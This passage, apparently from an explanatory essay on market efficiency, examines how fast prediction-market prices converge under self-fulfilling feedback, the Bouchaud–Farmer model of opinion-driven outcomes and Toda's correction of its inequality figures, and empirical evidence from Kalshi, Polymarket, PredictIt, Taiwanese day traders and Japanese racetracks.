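| α = 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| α = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 1, with a logarithm | 0.62 |
| q = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.99 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| q = 1 − p | 0.5 | −1 | 1.03 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In all four self-reinforcing games, the simulated exponent is closer to the 2009 formula than to the corrected exponent for a single run, which counts somewhat against the correction. The 2009 formula doesn't fit perfectly either. The paper warns that it will be inaccurate when a slope is near 1 at an interior fixed point or near 0 at an end, and uses this to explain the gaps between the formula and the simulations at α = 0.75 and α = 2.

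The exact recursion rules out the paper's formula for straight-line maps, but these curved maps behave differently. One reason is that average inefficiency across runs can fall much more slowly than inefficiency in any single run. Some runs start near a fixed point that repels the price, and take a long time to move away. If the slope at that point is m, the distance from it grows as t^(m−1), multiplied by a random factor that depends on luck in the early rounds. A run is still nearby after t rounds only if this factor is smaller than about t^(−(m−1)). The chance of that is roughly proportional to t^(−(m−1)), so the share of runs still near the point falls at this rate.

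When α is 0.75, the slope at 0 and 1 is 1.08. The ends repel the price, but so weakly that the number of rounds must grow more than 5,000-fold to halve the share of runs still on their way to the centre. These runs eventually account for nearly all of the average inefficiency, which therefore falls with an exponent of about 0.08. This is closer to the simulated exponent of 0.13 than the paper's 0.25. The last column of the table gives the slower of the two rates in each game.

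Many runs take this slow route. With α at 0.75, the first eight tosses all come out the same in about 17 per cent of runs, compared with fewer than 1 per cent for a fair coin. The price is then 0.1 or 0.9. At a price of 0.1 the true probability is 0.116, and the price drifts up so slowly that the total number of rounds must grow about 57-fold before it reaches 0.2. If the map were a straight line with the same slope at the centre, the total would need to grow only about threefold. Cleo's growth rate also rises from 0.0014 to 0.0035 a round as the price moves from 0.1 to 0.2, because the gap between the true probability and the price widens.

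Averaging over runs explains the result for α = 0.75 but not the others, where the simulated exponents remain closer to the paper's formula. The remaining difference probably comes from the finite length of the runs. With α at 1.5, for example, the price moves away from 0.5 towards 0 or 1. It takes about 170 times as many rounds to reach 0.9 as to reach 0.6, and Cleo earns more at 0.9 (0.010 a round) than at 0.6 (0.004). The decline that the corrected exponent describes begins only after that, so an exponent fitted to a period that includes some of these earlier rounds will be too low.

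Much longer simulations with α at 0.5, 1.5 and 2 could test this explanation. If it is right, the exponents should rise towards 0.62, 0.46 and 0.59, rather than stay near 0.50, 0.23 and 0.30 as the 2009 formula predicts. The simulations would need more than 3,000 bettors for the power law to last that long. A straight-line map with a slope of 0.75 would be an easier test because it has no repelling fixed points. For that map, the two formulas give exponents of 0.50 and 0.25.

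### A slope of 0.9

Suppose the map is a straight line with a slope of 0.9, so the true probability moves by nine-tenths of any change in the price. The corrected exponent is then 0.2. For inefficiency to fall to a tenth of its current level, the number of rounds has to grow by a factor of 100,000, so a market that has run for 100 rounds would need about ten million. Under the 2009 formula the factor would be 10^10, and without feedback it would be 10.

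After 100 rounds, Cleo's growth rate in the market with feedback is less than half of the 0.005 she could earn without feedback, because the true probability stays close to the price. But her rate hardly falls after that, and after 10,000 rounds she earns about ten times as much per round as she would without feedback. Over a million rounds, her expected log gains add up to more than 200, compared with about 7 without feedback.

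The main qualitative conclusion of Cherkashin and colleagues holds under both formulas. Inefficiency never falls faster than 1/t when there is money on every belief, and it falls more and more slowly as the slope at an interior fixed point approaches one. In the paper's formula any positive slope lowers the exponent, but in the corrected version the exponent stays at 1 until the slope reaches 1/2. A market in which betting has a modest effect on the outcome should therefore become efficient about as quickly as one in which it has none, provided no run gets stuck near another fixed point on the way.

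### Slow and already efficient

In both formulas, the time inefficiency takes to fall grows without limit as the slope approaches one. Yet in the purely subjective game, where the slope is one everywhere, there is no inefficiency. These results are consistent because the exponent describes only how fast inefficiency falls. The size of the inefficiency also depends on the factor (1−μ)², which goes to zero as the slope approaches one.

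In a market whose map has the same slope as the Friedman urn that adds 1,000 balls of the drawn color and one of the other, the true probability at a price of 0.6 is about 0.5998. Cleo would need more than eight million rounds at that price to double her money. The price will practically never return to 0.5, but she would gain almost nothing from knowing that it should.

The slope can also equal one at a single point. In the model of customers who ask three earlier ones, this happens at equal market shares when the probability of following the majority is exactly 5/6. If a betting market had the same map, q − p would equal −(4/3)y³, with no term proportional to y. The pull toward 0.5 would then weaken so quickly near that point that the price's distance from it would shrink only as 1/√(ln t), slower than any power law. Franchini reports similar logarithmic behaviour at the critical point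 of a model of magnetic growth. The price would typically need about 10^65 rounds to get within 0.05 of the fixed point. Cleo's growth rate would fall faster than the distance, roughly as 3/(16(ln t)³), because the gap between the price and the true probability is proportional to the cube of the distance.

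## When opinion drives the outcome but money sets the price

With a reality map, an outcome's chance depends on the money staked on it. Some outcomes depend more on what people think, however little money they have. A thousand nervous households can start a slump by spending less, whether or not any of them has placed a bet. Bouchaud and Farmer (2023), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi Nonergodicity, and Wealth Inequality*, model an economy of this kind. (This is the economist Roger Farmer, not Doyne Farmer of *The Reality Game*, who suggested that the two work together.)

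In the model, the true probability q of a good outcome is the plain average of everyone's beliefs. Bouchaud and Farmer imagine an influential journalist who gauges public opinion, then writes an optimistic article with probability q and a pessimistic one otherwise. Firms pay a dividend only if the article is optimistic. People bet on the article, and the price p is the average of their beliefs weighted by wealth, as in the pool. Everyone's belief therefore affects the outcome equally, but the beliefs of the rich affect the price much more.

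### One round

Each round has five steps.

1. Everyone starts with a belief, and the plain average of these beliefs is q.
2. People spend the same fixed fraction of their wealth on consumption and divide the rest between Yes and No in proportion to their beliefs. These bets set the price.
3. The outcome is Yes with probability q, and the bets settle as they do in the pool.
4. Everyone moves their belief a fraction λ of the way towards what happened, which means towards 1 after a Yes and towards 0 after a No.
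5. Each person dies with a small probability δ. A newcomer takes their place, with average wealth and a random belief between 0 and 1.

Suppose Ann and Bob are the only two people, λ is 0.1, and neither dies. They start with equal wealth, so the two averages are the same at first.

| | At the start | After a Yes | After a No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's belief | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Bob's belief | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
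| Ann's share of the wealth | 0.50 | 0.667 | 0.25 |
| True probability (plain average) | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Price (wealth-weighted average) | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Cleo's growth rate, D(q\|\|p) | 0 | 0.008 | 0.016 |

After a Yes, both beliefs rise, which raises both the plain average and the price. Money also moves from Bob to Ann, which raises only the price. The price therefore reacts more strongly than the plain average. Cleo, who knows the plain average, can profit by putting 36 per cent of her money on No when only 30 per cent of the market's money is there.

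She earns D(q||p) a round whenever the two averages differ. They differ only if richer people hold different beliefs, on average, from poorer ones, so they are equal if everyone has the same wealth or if everyone agrees.

### Why people keep disagreeing

If nobody died and everyone gave all past outcomes equal weight, opinion would behave like the Pólya urn. It would settle at a random level, everyone would agree, and Cleo would have nothing to gain. Learning at a constant rate keeps opinion moving, because the latest outcome always gets the same weight. But it doesn't sustain disagreement by itself, because each round multiplies the difference between any two people's beliefs by 1−λ. Without newcomers, everyone would eventually become certain of the same outcome.

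The disagreement comes from the newcomers. Bouchaud and Farmer call deaths essential to their result and the self-fulfilling part secondary. If q wandered in the same way for some outside reason, the market would look the same.

In their simulations, a round is a week, people live for 50 years on average, and λ is about 0.02, so an outcome from a year ago has roughly a third the weight of the latest one. The standard deviation of beliefs across the population is then about four percentage points. Nearly all of this disagreement involves the roughly one-tenth of the population who arrived within the last five years.

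Opinion q moves by about one percentage point a week when it is near 0.5. Newcomers, whose average belief is 0.5, pull it back towards that level, but so weakly that its expected distance from 0.5 takes about 35 years to halve. Over many centuries, q spends equal time at every level between 0 and 1, but it can stay high or low for a whole 50-year period. Across possible histories, the 50-year average of q has a standard deviation of about 0.25, not much less than the 0.29 for q in a single week. Fifty years of data therefore give a poor estimate of the long-run average. Bouchaud and Farmer call such a process "quasi-non-ergodic", meaning that time averages do settle down, but too slowly to be useful within a human lifetime.

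Old data are also of little use for predicting next week. In simulations that mixed learners who discounted the past with learners who weighted all past outcomes equally, the first group made substantially smaller errors, whatever the proportion of each.

Bouchaud and Farmer say that betting on the long-run average of 0.5 would make an investor rich only if they lived for ever. With weekly bets, it wouldn't work even then, because the true probability is often far from 0.5 and the price is usually close to the true probability. Someone who always bet 0.5 would lose about 0.19 a week in log wealth, or half their money in under four weeks. The long-run average helps only with bets on outcomes many decades away.

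Opinion can also affect the outcome more than one for one. Bouchaud (2026), in *Non-Equilibrium Economics*, describes a version in which q follows an S-shaped curve as average belief rises. If the curve is steep enough in the middle, opinion stays near one of two levels for a long time, then suddenly switches to the other. Neither level is permanent because people forget, whereas with the reality maps early luck could decide the price for good. The wait between switches grows exponentially with 1/λ, so a factor of 1,000 in the wait at one learning rate becomes a factor of a million at half that rate.

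### What knowing the truth is worth

As in the pool, a trader's expected log gain is largest when the trader's belief equals the true probability. Bouchaud and Farmer conclude that a trader who follows Kelly's rule should try to predict the true probability, not the price. In this economy, predicting the true probability means predicting average opinion.

Bouchaud and Farmer argue that if people lived forever, the most accurate would become infinitely richer than everyone else, and the price would equal the true probability. But in their model, accurate people die before their accuracy pays off, and the richest are those who made bold bets that happened to win.

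This argument works only if large gaps between p and q are brief, though small ones can last. People who have been in the market for decades forecast well, because q is mostly an average of beliefs like theirs. Their one systematic error is to ignore the newcomers' pull towards 0.5, so when q is 0.8, they believe it is about 0.806. If they held nearly all the money, Cleo's money would grow by about 0.01% a week, and after 50 years she would be only about a third richer than someone who had always bet the market price. But if q were 0.5 and the price stayed at 0.55 for those 50 years, her money would multiply more than 400,000 times.

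In a simulation of a million people over 300 years, the price was within 1 per cent of the true probability much of the time, but was sometimes off by more than 15 per cent. How much Cleo gains from a 15 per cent gap depends heavily on q. If q is 0.5 and the price is 0.575, her money grows at a rate of 0.011 a week, enough to double in 14 months. If q is 0.05 and the price is 0.0575, the rate is only 0.0005.

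### A mistake in the inequality figures

Bouchaud and Farmer reported that their economy produces about as much inequality as real countries have. They put median wealth at 39 per cent of the mean and the Gini coefficient at 0.70, where 0 means that everyone has equal wealth and values near 1 mean that a few people have almost everything. In a September 2026 comment that shares their paper's title, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi Nonergodicity, and Wealth Inequality*, Toda shows that these figures do not describe the distribution of wealth at any one time.

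The simulation program recorded everyone's wealth on 250 dates. It then averaged each family line's wealth over those dates (a family line is a person and the successive newcomers who replace them) and measured inequality between the averages. This hides most of the inequality. If two families took turns owning everything, their averages would be equal and the Gini coefficient would be zero, even though on every date one family or the other had nothing.

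Toda reran the program with a million people and the same random numbers. The Gini coefficient was 0.697 for averaged wealth, matching the published figure, but 0.883 for wealth on the final date. Median wealth on that date was about 0.5 per cent of the mean. With 10,000 people, the coefficient for averaged wealth fell from 0.758 over 50 years to 0.570 over 1,000, while the coefficient for the final date showed no trend. Over a long enough run, the published method would give a coefficient of zero, which means perfect equality.

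The low median makes sense given how newcomers bet. Suppose the true probability and the price both stay near 0.5, and a newcomer starts out believing 0.8. Each week, their belief moves towards 0.5 by about 2 per cent of the remaining distance, and they bet their whole wealth according to that belief. By the time they have learned, their expected log wealth has fallen by about 5, so they typically have less than 1 per cent of what they started with. A lucky run of Yeses would make them rich instead. Once they have learned, they make the same bets as other experienced people, so their relative wealth stays the same. Toda finds that almost all differences in wealth arise in the first few years of a 50-year life. Wealth here includes future income, which people can borrow against, so the median person has pledged nearly all their future income to creditors.

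Toda also found two programming errors. One slightly misprices the contracts, and the other lets people update their beliefs on an outcome before their bets on it settle. Correcting both raises the coefficient for the final date from 0.892 to 0.914 in a population of 10,000, so neither explains the published 0.70. The same program produced the price gaps given above. These gaps do not depend on averaging wealth over time, but the second error could have affected them.

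Bouchaud and Farmer also claim that the wealth of the very rich follows a power law with an exponent of 1.4. That estimate comes from the averaged data too, and Toda shows that the supporting derivation describes a different process, in which a person's returns don't depend on their wealth. The derivation's formulas give exponents of about 1.04 and 1.001 for this economy. The wealth of the very rich may still follow a power law, but nobody has established that it does. Bouchaud's review repeated the claim in July, before Toda's comment appeared. Bouchaud and Farmer do not seem to have published a reply.

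The main mechanism still holds after the correction. People still disagree, their bets make wealth very unequal, and the price can differ from the true probability. Inequality is greater than the paper reported, so a few rich people have more influence over the price.

Bouchaud and Farmer suggest that a wealth tax would bring the price closer to the truth. This is plausible in their economy, because the truth there is the plain average of opinions, and the price would equal that average if everyone had the same wealth.

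### Markets that newcomers keep entering

In *Market selection in large economies*, Massari (2019) studies a market with infinitely many traders and no newcomers. Prices in this market become efficient even if lucky traders with wrong beliefs drive out accurate ones. Disagreement can last when newcomers arrive, as in Beddock's (2021) model, where differences in belief persist from one generation to the next.

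New money can keep a market inefficient even if opinion has no effect on the outcome. Suppose a coin is fair and some of the bettors know it. Each round, a random 1 per cent of all bettors leave, and newcomers with average wealth, who all put the probability at 0.6, replace them. The informed group's log share rises by D(q||p) a round from betting and falls by 0.01 from departures. When the price is near 0.5, the group wins too little to offset departures and its share shrinks, but near 0.6 it wins 0.020 a round and recovers. The group can neither take over nor disappear, so its winnings must average 0.01 a round in the long run. Cleo earns the same average rate, so her money keeps doubling about every 69 rounds indefinitely.

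If 3 per cent of the bettors leave each round, the informed group loses 0.030 a round to departures and can win back at most 0.020, so it disappears and the price goes to 0.6. Selection still favours the better forecasters, but bettors with wrong beliefs bring in money faster than the better forecasters can win it.

If some newcomers are informed, the price is more accurate on average, but it never settles, because people with different beliefs always have money.

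The log-loss bound limits the damage. Suppose a group that knows the true probability starts with a share w of the money, and a fraction δ of the bettors leaves each round. Departures multiply the group's share by 1−δ every time, so the earlier proof now gives

L ≤ L_i + ln(1/w) + t ln(1/(1−δ)),

where L_i is the group's total log loss. In the long run, Cleo can therefore earn no more than about δ a round, whatever the newcomers believe. If bettors stay for 50 years on average, that is about 2 per cent a year. If they stay for only 50 rounds, it is 2 per cent a round, and a market that gains and loses bettors that quickly (the next section looks at newcomers in actual markets) could remain very profitable for someone who knows the odds.

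## What betting and trading records show

If selection makes a real market efficient, the same accounts should keep winning. They should gain influence by betting their winnings rather than through new deposits. Prices should also be more accurate than if everyone had kept their starting stake.

The point about winnings is the hardest to check because exchanges publish trading volume, not traders' wealth. Someone who buys and sells a hundred times with the same $1,000 generates at least $100,000 of volume, but their share of the wealth may not have changed.

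### One election on Kalshi

Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, analysed anonymised trades from Kalshi, a regulated US exchange. The data run from 4 October 2024, when Kalshi first listed election contracts, to election day on 5 November.

The Brier score measures accuracy as the squared gap between a forecast and the outcome (counted as 1 or 0). Lower is better, and a constant forecast of 50 per cent scores 0.25. Over the last month of the presidential race, Kalshi's prices had an average score of 0.185, compared with 0.241 for Nate Silver's poll-based model and 0.252 for both FiveThirtyEight's and The Economist's. Polymarket, a larger offshore exchange, did best with 0.166. The exception was a group of 24 House races, in which people traded only $236,000 and FiveThirtyEight scored 0.192 to Kalshi's 0.241.

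The presidential scores are weaker evidence than they look, because they all depend on one outcome. Kalshi put Trump's chance at about 57 per cent on average. Had Harris won, the same prices would have scored about 0.33, worse than any of the models. If a forecaster who said 57 per cent and one who said 50 had started with equal money and bet against each other, Trump's victory would have left the first with 53 per cent of their combined money. Company earnings offer many more outcomes. According to City AM's *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?*, prediction markets correctly predicted 78 per cent of earnings results a day ahead, against 62 per cent for analysts.

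Crane and Strumpf also grouped Kalshi's traders by how often they traded. The return in the table is profit after fees divided by the dollar volume traded.

| Trades per user | Share of users | Share of volume | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0% | 0.1% | −55.9% |
| 2–10 | 57.4% | 1.9% | −9.6% |
| 11–100 | 24.3% | 4.7% | −9.5% |
| 101–5,000 | 5.1% | 14.6% | −1.6% |
| More than 5,000 | 0.2% | 78.7% | +1.5% |

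Most of the money must have come from outside these markets, though it looks like selection gave the most successful group most of the trading. The presidential contracts paid out only after the election, so nobody could reinvest a payout from them during the month. Traders could still profit by selling at a higher price than they had paid, but reinvested profits can hardly explain why daily purchases rose from $0.3 million on the first day to $114 million on the last.

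Crane and Strumpf warn against reading the returns as a measure of skill. People may stop after a losing first bet, while those whose first bet gains have more money to continue. About half of the difference in returns reflects which side people took. Of the money one-trade users put into the presidential contracts, 73 per cent was on Harris.

Among users with more than 100 trades, four-fifths of the volume came from those who held substantial positions on both sides rather than picking a winner. They paid prices that implied a 51.4 per cent chance of winning, and 50.7 per cent of their purchases won. The others mostly backed one side and did much better, winning 59.6 per cent of the time at prices that implied 51.0 per cent, but one election is too little evidence to tell whether that was skill or luck.

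Crane and Strumpf attribute Kalshi's accuracy to financial incentives. Casual traders from Republican areas put about seven percentage points more of their money on Republican positions than those from Democratic areas did. Among users with more than 100 trades, there was no difference. This supports Fama's idea that a few well-funded traders can keep a price accurate, but it doesn't show that such traders got their funds by winning earlier bets on Kalshi.

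### Markets that limit their winners

PredictIt, a smaller US exchange, capped each person's investment in a contract at $850, so successful forecasters could not keep increasing their stakes. Its score for the 2024 presidential race was 0.219, between the scores of the models and those of the exchanges without a cap. In PredictIt's 2016 market, registered Republicans placed 58 per cent of their shares on Trump and registered Democrats placed 36 per cent, a much wider gap than Crane and Strumpf estimated for Kalshi.

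We would expect this if a market's efficiency depends on winners reinvesting their profits. But the cap also stops rich newcomers from making large bets, so the comparison can't separate the effect of reinvested winnings from the effect of money traders already had. PredictIt's disadvantage was small in the two battleground states it listed, where it scored 0.193 and Kalshi scored 0.182.

Traditional sportsbooks often limit or ban customers who win consistently, while Polymarket does not, according to Finance Magnates' *100,000 Polymarket Wallets Lost at Least $1,000, Bloomberg Analysis Shows*. If accurate odds required winners to build up their stakes, as the selection argument holds, bookmakers' odds should be worse. But in Crane and Strumpf's comparison, a consensus of about two dozen British bookmakers scored 0.179 for the presidential race, slightly better than Kalshi. The bookmakers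 may have copied prices from the exchanges, so this doesn't prove that selection is unnecessary, but it does show that a firm can offer accurate odds without letting its own winning customers build up their stakes.

### Do the same accounts keep winning?

Polymarket settles trades on a public blockchain, so researchers can follow accounts for years. Hosseinzadeh, Hosseiny and Jafari (2026), in *Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets*, examined 1.14 billion trades by 3.1 million wallets between November 2022 and August 2026. The top 1 per cent of wallets accounted for 79.2 per cent of the money traded. This figure measures trading rather than holdings, and one person can own several wallets.

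Hosseinzadeh and colleagues caution that people who risk more money do not necessarily have better information. In their data on the presidential market in September 2024, the top 5 per cent of buyers each spent at least $2,788. Among these buyers, more wallets bought only Harris contracts (334) than only Trump contracts (251), even though Harris lost.

Profits are concentrated too. Jia and Sun (2026), in *Beyond Profit Rankings*, found that 69 per cent of 1.5 million Polymarket wallets lost money, while the top 1 per cent took 89 per cent of all gains. Luck alone can produce the same pattern, as it does in the purely subjective game. To detect skill, we need to know whether past winners keep winning.

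The strongest evidence that betting among forecasters makes a market efficient comes from *Prediction Market Accuracy* (2026), by Gómez-Cram, Guo and colleagues, who studied 1.72 million Polymarket accounts from 2023 to 2025. The Jerusalem Post reports that about 3 per cent of traders accounted for most price discovery, the movement of prices towards the eventual outcome. The researchers identified skilled traders by comparing the sides they took with randomly chosen ones. LeCompte's *Wisdom of a Few?* reports that 44 per cent of the traders classed as skilled were still skilled when tested on new data.

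Studies of profits give weaker results. *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?* (Akey, Grégoire and colleagues, 2026) analysed 588 million Polymarket trades and found that monthly performance was only modestly persistent, perhaps because of how accounts entered the sample. It also found that successful traders tend to use limit orders, which offer to trade at a stated price and wait for somebody to accept, while unsuccessful traders tend to accept whatever price is available. Some of the winners' income may therefore be payment for waiting. The betting pool has no such payment because everyone in it trades at the same price.

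Jia and Sun tested whether profits persisted from week to week among 1,101 wallets that they had chosen for their good records. A wallet that made money one week had 2.63 times the odds of making money the next week as a wallet that had not. For example, if the chance of a profit was 40 per cent after a week without one, it would be 64 per cent after a profitable week. But the weeks without profit included some in which a wallet's profit was exactly zero. When Jia and Sun left these out, knowing the previous week's result barely improved their predictions. Much of the apparent persistence may therefore come from inactive wallets that stay inactive.

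They also copied the wallets' trades with real money and lost $3.04 on 20 purchases of about a dollar each. A larger simulation made $44, but one trade on the cryptocurrency ether made $56, so the other trades lost about $12 overall. The copier usually paid about a cent more per share than the original trader. This test lasted less than two weeks, so it is better evidence of how hard it is to follow skilled traders than of whether they exist.

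Trading skill seems to last in at least one related market. *Public Trader Identity* (2026) ranks wallets on Hyperliquid, a cryptocurrency exchange, by how prices move after their trades. The rankings in two successive periods had a correlation of 0.52, and 91 per cent of the top tenth in the first period traded again in the second. Some wallets may rank highly simply because their owners react faster than others to price changes elsewhere.

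The link between skilled accounts and better prices is less certain. The Jerusalem Post reports that prices on Polymarket were closer to the outcome when skilled accounts made up more of the trading. We would expect this from selection, but skilled traders may also prefer markets with plenty of public information, where prices would be accurate anyway. None of these studies establishes whether skilled accounts became large by winning or by depositing more. Polymarket has also gained many users recently. Gómez-Cram and colleagues counted 1.72 million accounts up to 2025, and Hosseinzadeh and colleagues counted 3.1 million wallets by August 2026. The two teams may have counted differently, but many of the accounts are probably too new to owe much of their money to past winnings.

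### Losing traders who stay

The selection argument also assumes that bad forecasters run out of money or stop. The longest record of how losing traders behave covers every day trader on the Taiwan Stock Exchange from 1992 to 2006 (Barber, Lee and colleagues, 2018, *Learning Fast or Slow*). A day trader buys and sells the same share within a day, almost certainly to speculate.

Of the people who had day traded on at least ten days, 44 per cent were still active after one year, 24 per cent after two and 15 per cent after three. Large losses made people more likely to quit. Traders who had lost an average of 0.85 to 0.90 per cent a day were 72 per cent more likely to quit than those who had barely made a profit, compared with only 6 per cent for traders who had lost 0.25 to 0.30 per cent a day.

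Day traders with past losses quit at a slightly higher rate than those with past profits, so exit slowly shifts the mix towards profitable traders. Each month, Barber and colleagues compared the two groups among traders with at least 50 days of experience. Those with past losses had a 95.3 per cent chance of day trading again within twelve months, compared with 96.4 per cent for those with past profits. If these rates applied every month for a year, about 56 per cent of the losers and 64 per cent of the winners would remain.

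Unprofitable traders still accounted for most day trading. People with at least ten days of experience and a record of losses generated 72 per cent of day-trading volume over the whole period and about 80 per cent in the last few years. Only the most experienced profitable traders could expect further profits after costs. They made up less than 3 per cent of day traders and less than 10 per cent of day-trading volume.

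Day traders as a group lost money in each of the 15 years, with an average loss of about 0.24 per cent a day after costs. At that rate, someone who put all their money into such trades every day would lose half of it in about 290 days. Yet many people with more than 400 days of experience kept trading, although in a typical month only 9 per cent of them had made a profit over their careers. They presumably risked only part of their savings or, unlike bettors in the pool, topped up their accounts from wages.

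Suppose the bettors who know the true odds leave a pool at the same rate as Taiwan's experienced winners, about 3.6 per cent a month, and take their money with them. Under the log-loss bound from the previous section, Cleo could then double her money as often as every 19 months for ever, but she might make much less.

### Odds that settle before anyone has won

Racetrack odds converge for a different reason, and researchers have measured how fast. In *Component Ratios of Independent and Herding Betters in a Racetrack Betting Market*, Mori and Hisakado (2010) tracked each horse's share of the bets as betting progressed in 2,471 Japanese races from 2008, and compared it with the horse's final share. The average squared gap between the two fell in proportion to t to the power −0.488 for roughly the first 30,000 bets, where t is the number of bets so far in that race.

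That exponent looks like the ones in earlier sections, but in those sections t counted settled rounds. Here, all the betting takes place before the race, so no bettor has yet won money from another. The gap also measures distance from the final odds, not from the horse's true chance of winning.

Mori and Hisakado attribute the slow convergence to copying. If everyone bet independently, the squared gap would fall as 1/t. In their model, a quarter of bettors use their own information, and three-quarters choose horses in proportion to the bets already placed. If a horse's true chance of winning is w and its current share of the bets is x, the next bet goes to it with probability w/4 + 3x/4. This is an urn with a slope of 3/4, for which the corrected formula in the section on speed gives an exponent of −0.5. This matches the measured exponent, but it isn't an independent test, because they used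 that exponent to estimate the proportion of copiers.

The odds also became more informative during the betting. The closing odds ranked a randomly chosen winner above a randomly chosen loser about 84 per cent of the time. Prices can therefore improve a lot as information arrives, without any transfer of wealth. To find selection at a racetrack, we would have to follow the same bettors from race to race and see whether the odds improved over the years. This would be harder because the track's cut left bettors with only about 79 per cent of what they staked, so they had to keep bringing new money.

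### Contests with no deposits

Play-money markets could provide a cleaner test. If everyone starts with the same balance and nobody can buy more, traders differ in influence only because of their past results. A researcher could then recalculate each price as if everyone still had their opening balance. If the actual prices were more accurate than the recalculated ones, the reallocation of play money among traders would explain the difference. Nobody seems to have published this comparison.

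*Crowd Prediction Systems* reports the most relevant large experiment, with data from more than 1,300 forecasters and 147 questions. It compares a market where traders deal directly with each other with one where an automated market maker always quotes a price. The automated market was more accurate. Robin Hanson, who devised its pricing rule, notes in Overcoming Bias' *Elite-Only Financial Markets* that the automated market did about as well as a complex method of combining forecasts from polls. So a market can match a good statistical method, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the market's accuracy came from successful traders gaining influence.

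### How much can reallocation explain?

Betting among forecasters probably does very little to make presidential election markets efficient. Suppose a candidate's true chance of winning in 2024 was 57 per cent and the market price was 50. A Kelly bettor who knew the true chance would have gained about 0.01 in expected log wealth. At that rate, they would need about 70 elections, or 280 years, to double their money. Presidential elections are too rare for this kind of advantage to shift much wealth, so people who bet well on them must get most of their capital elsewhere.

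As early as 1900, many election bettors had money before they bet. Crane and Strumpf matched 80 people whom newspapers had named as bettors on that year's election to census records. Of those with a known occupation, 44 per cent were bankers or brokers, compared with 0.6 per cent of New York's men, though newspapers probably favoured prominent bettors. The favourite in the New York betting markets won every presidential election from 1884 to 1940 except one.

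Informed traders can also correct a price without first winning money from other traders. In economist Albert Kyle's model, an informed trader keeps buying while a contract is too cheap, and the price rises because others respond to the purchases without knowing who is behind them. *Price Formation in Field Prediction Markets* (2022) reports strong evidence for this model in real prediction markets. The trader needs enough money to move the price, but that money can come from any source.

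Reallocation could matter more on Polymarket because it has hosted more than 760,000 events. With the same advantage as in the election example, a bettor would need about 470 independent bets to become 99 times as rich as a rival who started with equal money. Someone who found ten such bets a week could do that in less than a year. If the skill that Gómez-Cram and colleagues found is real, some accounts may well have grown this way, but nobody has measured how much those accounts improved prices.

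Almost none of Kalshi's accuracy in 2024 seems to have come from money moving between traders within its election markets. Most of it probably came from traders who arrived with money and used it carefully. Some of them may have earned that money by forecasting well in other markets, in which case the selection happened before they reached Kalshi.
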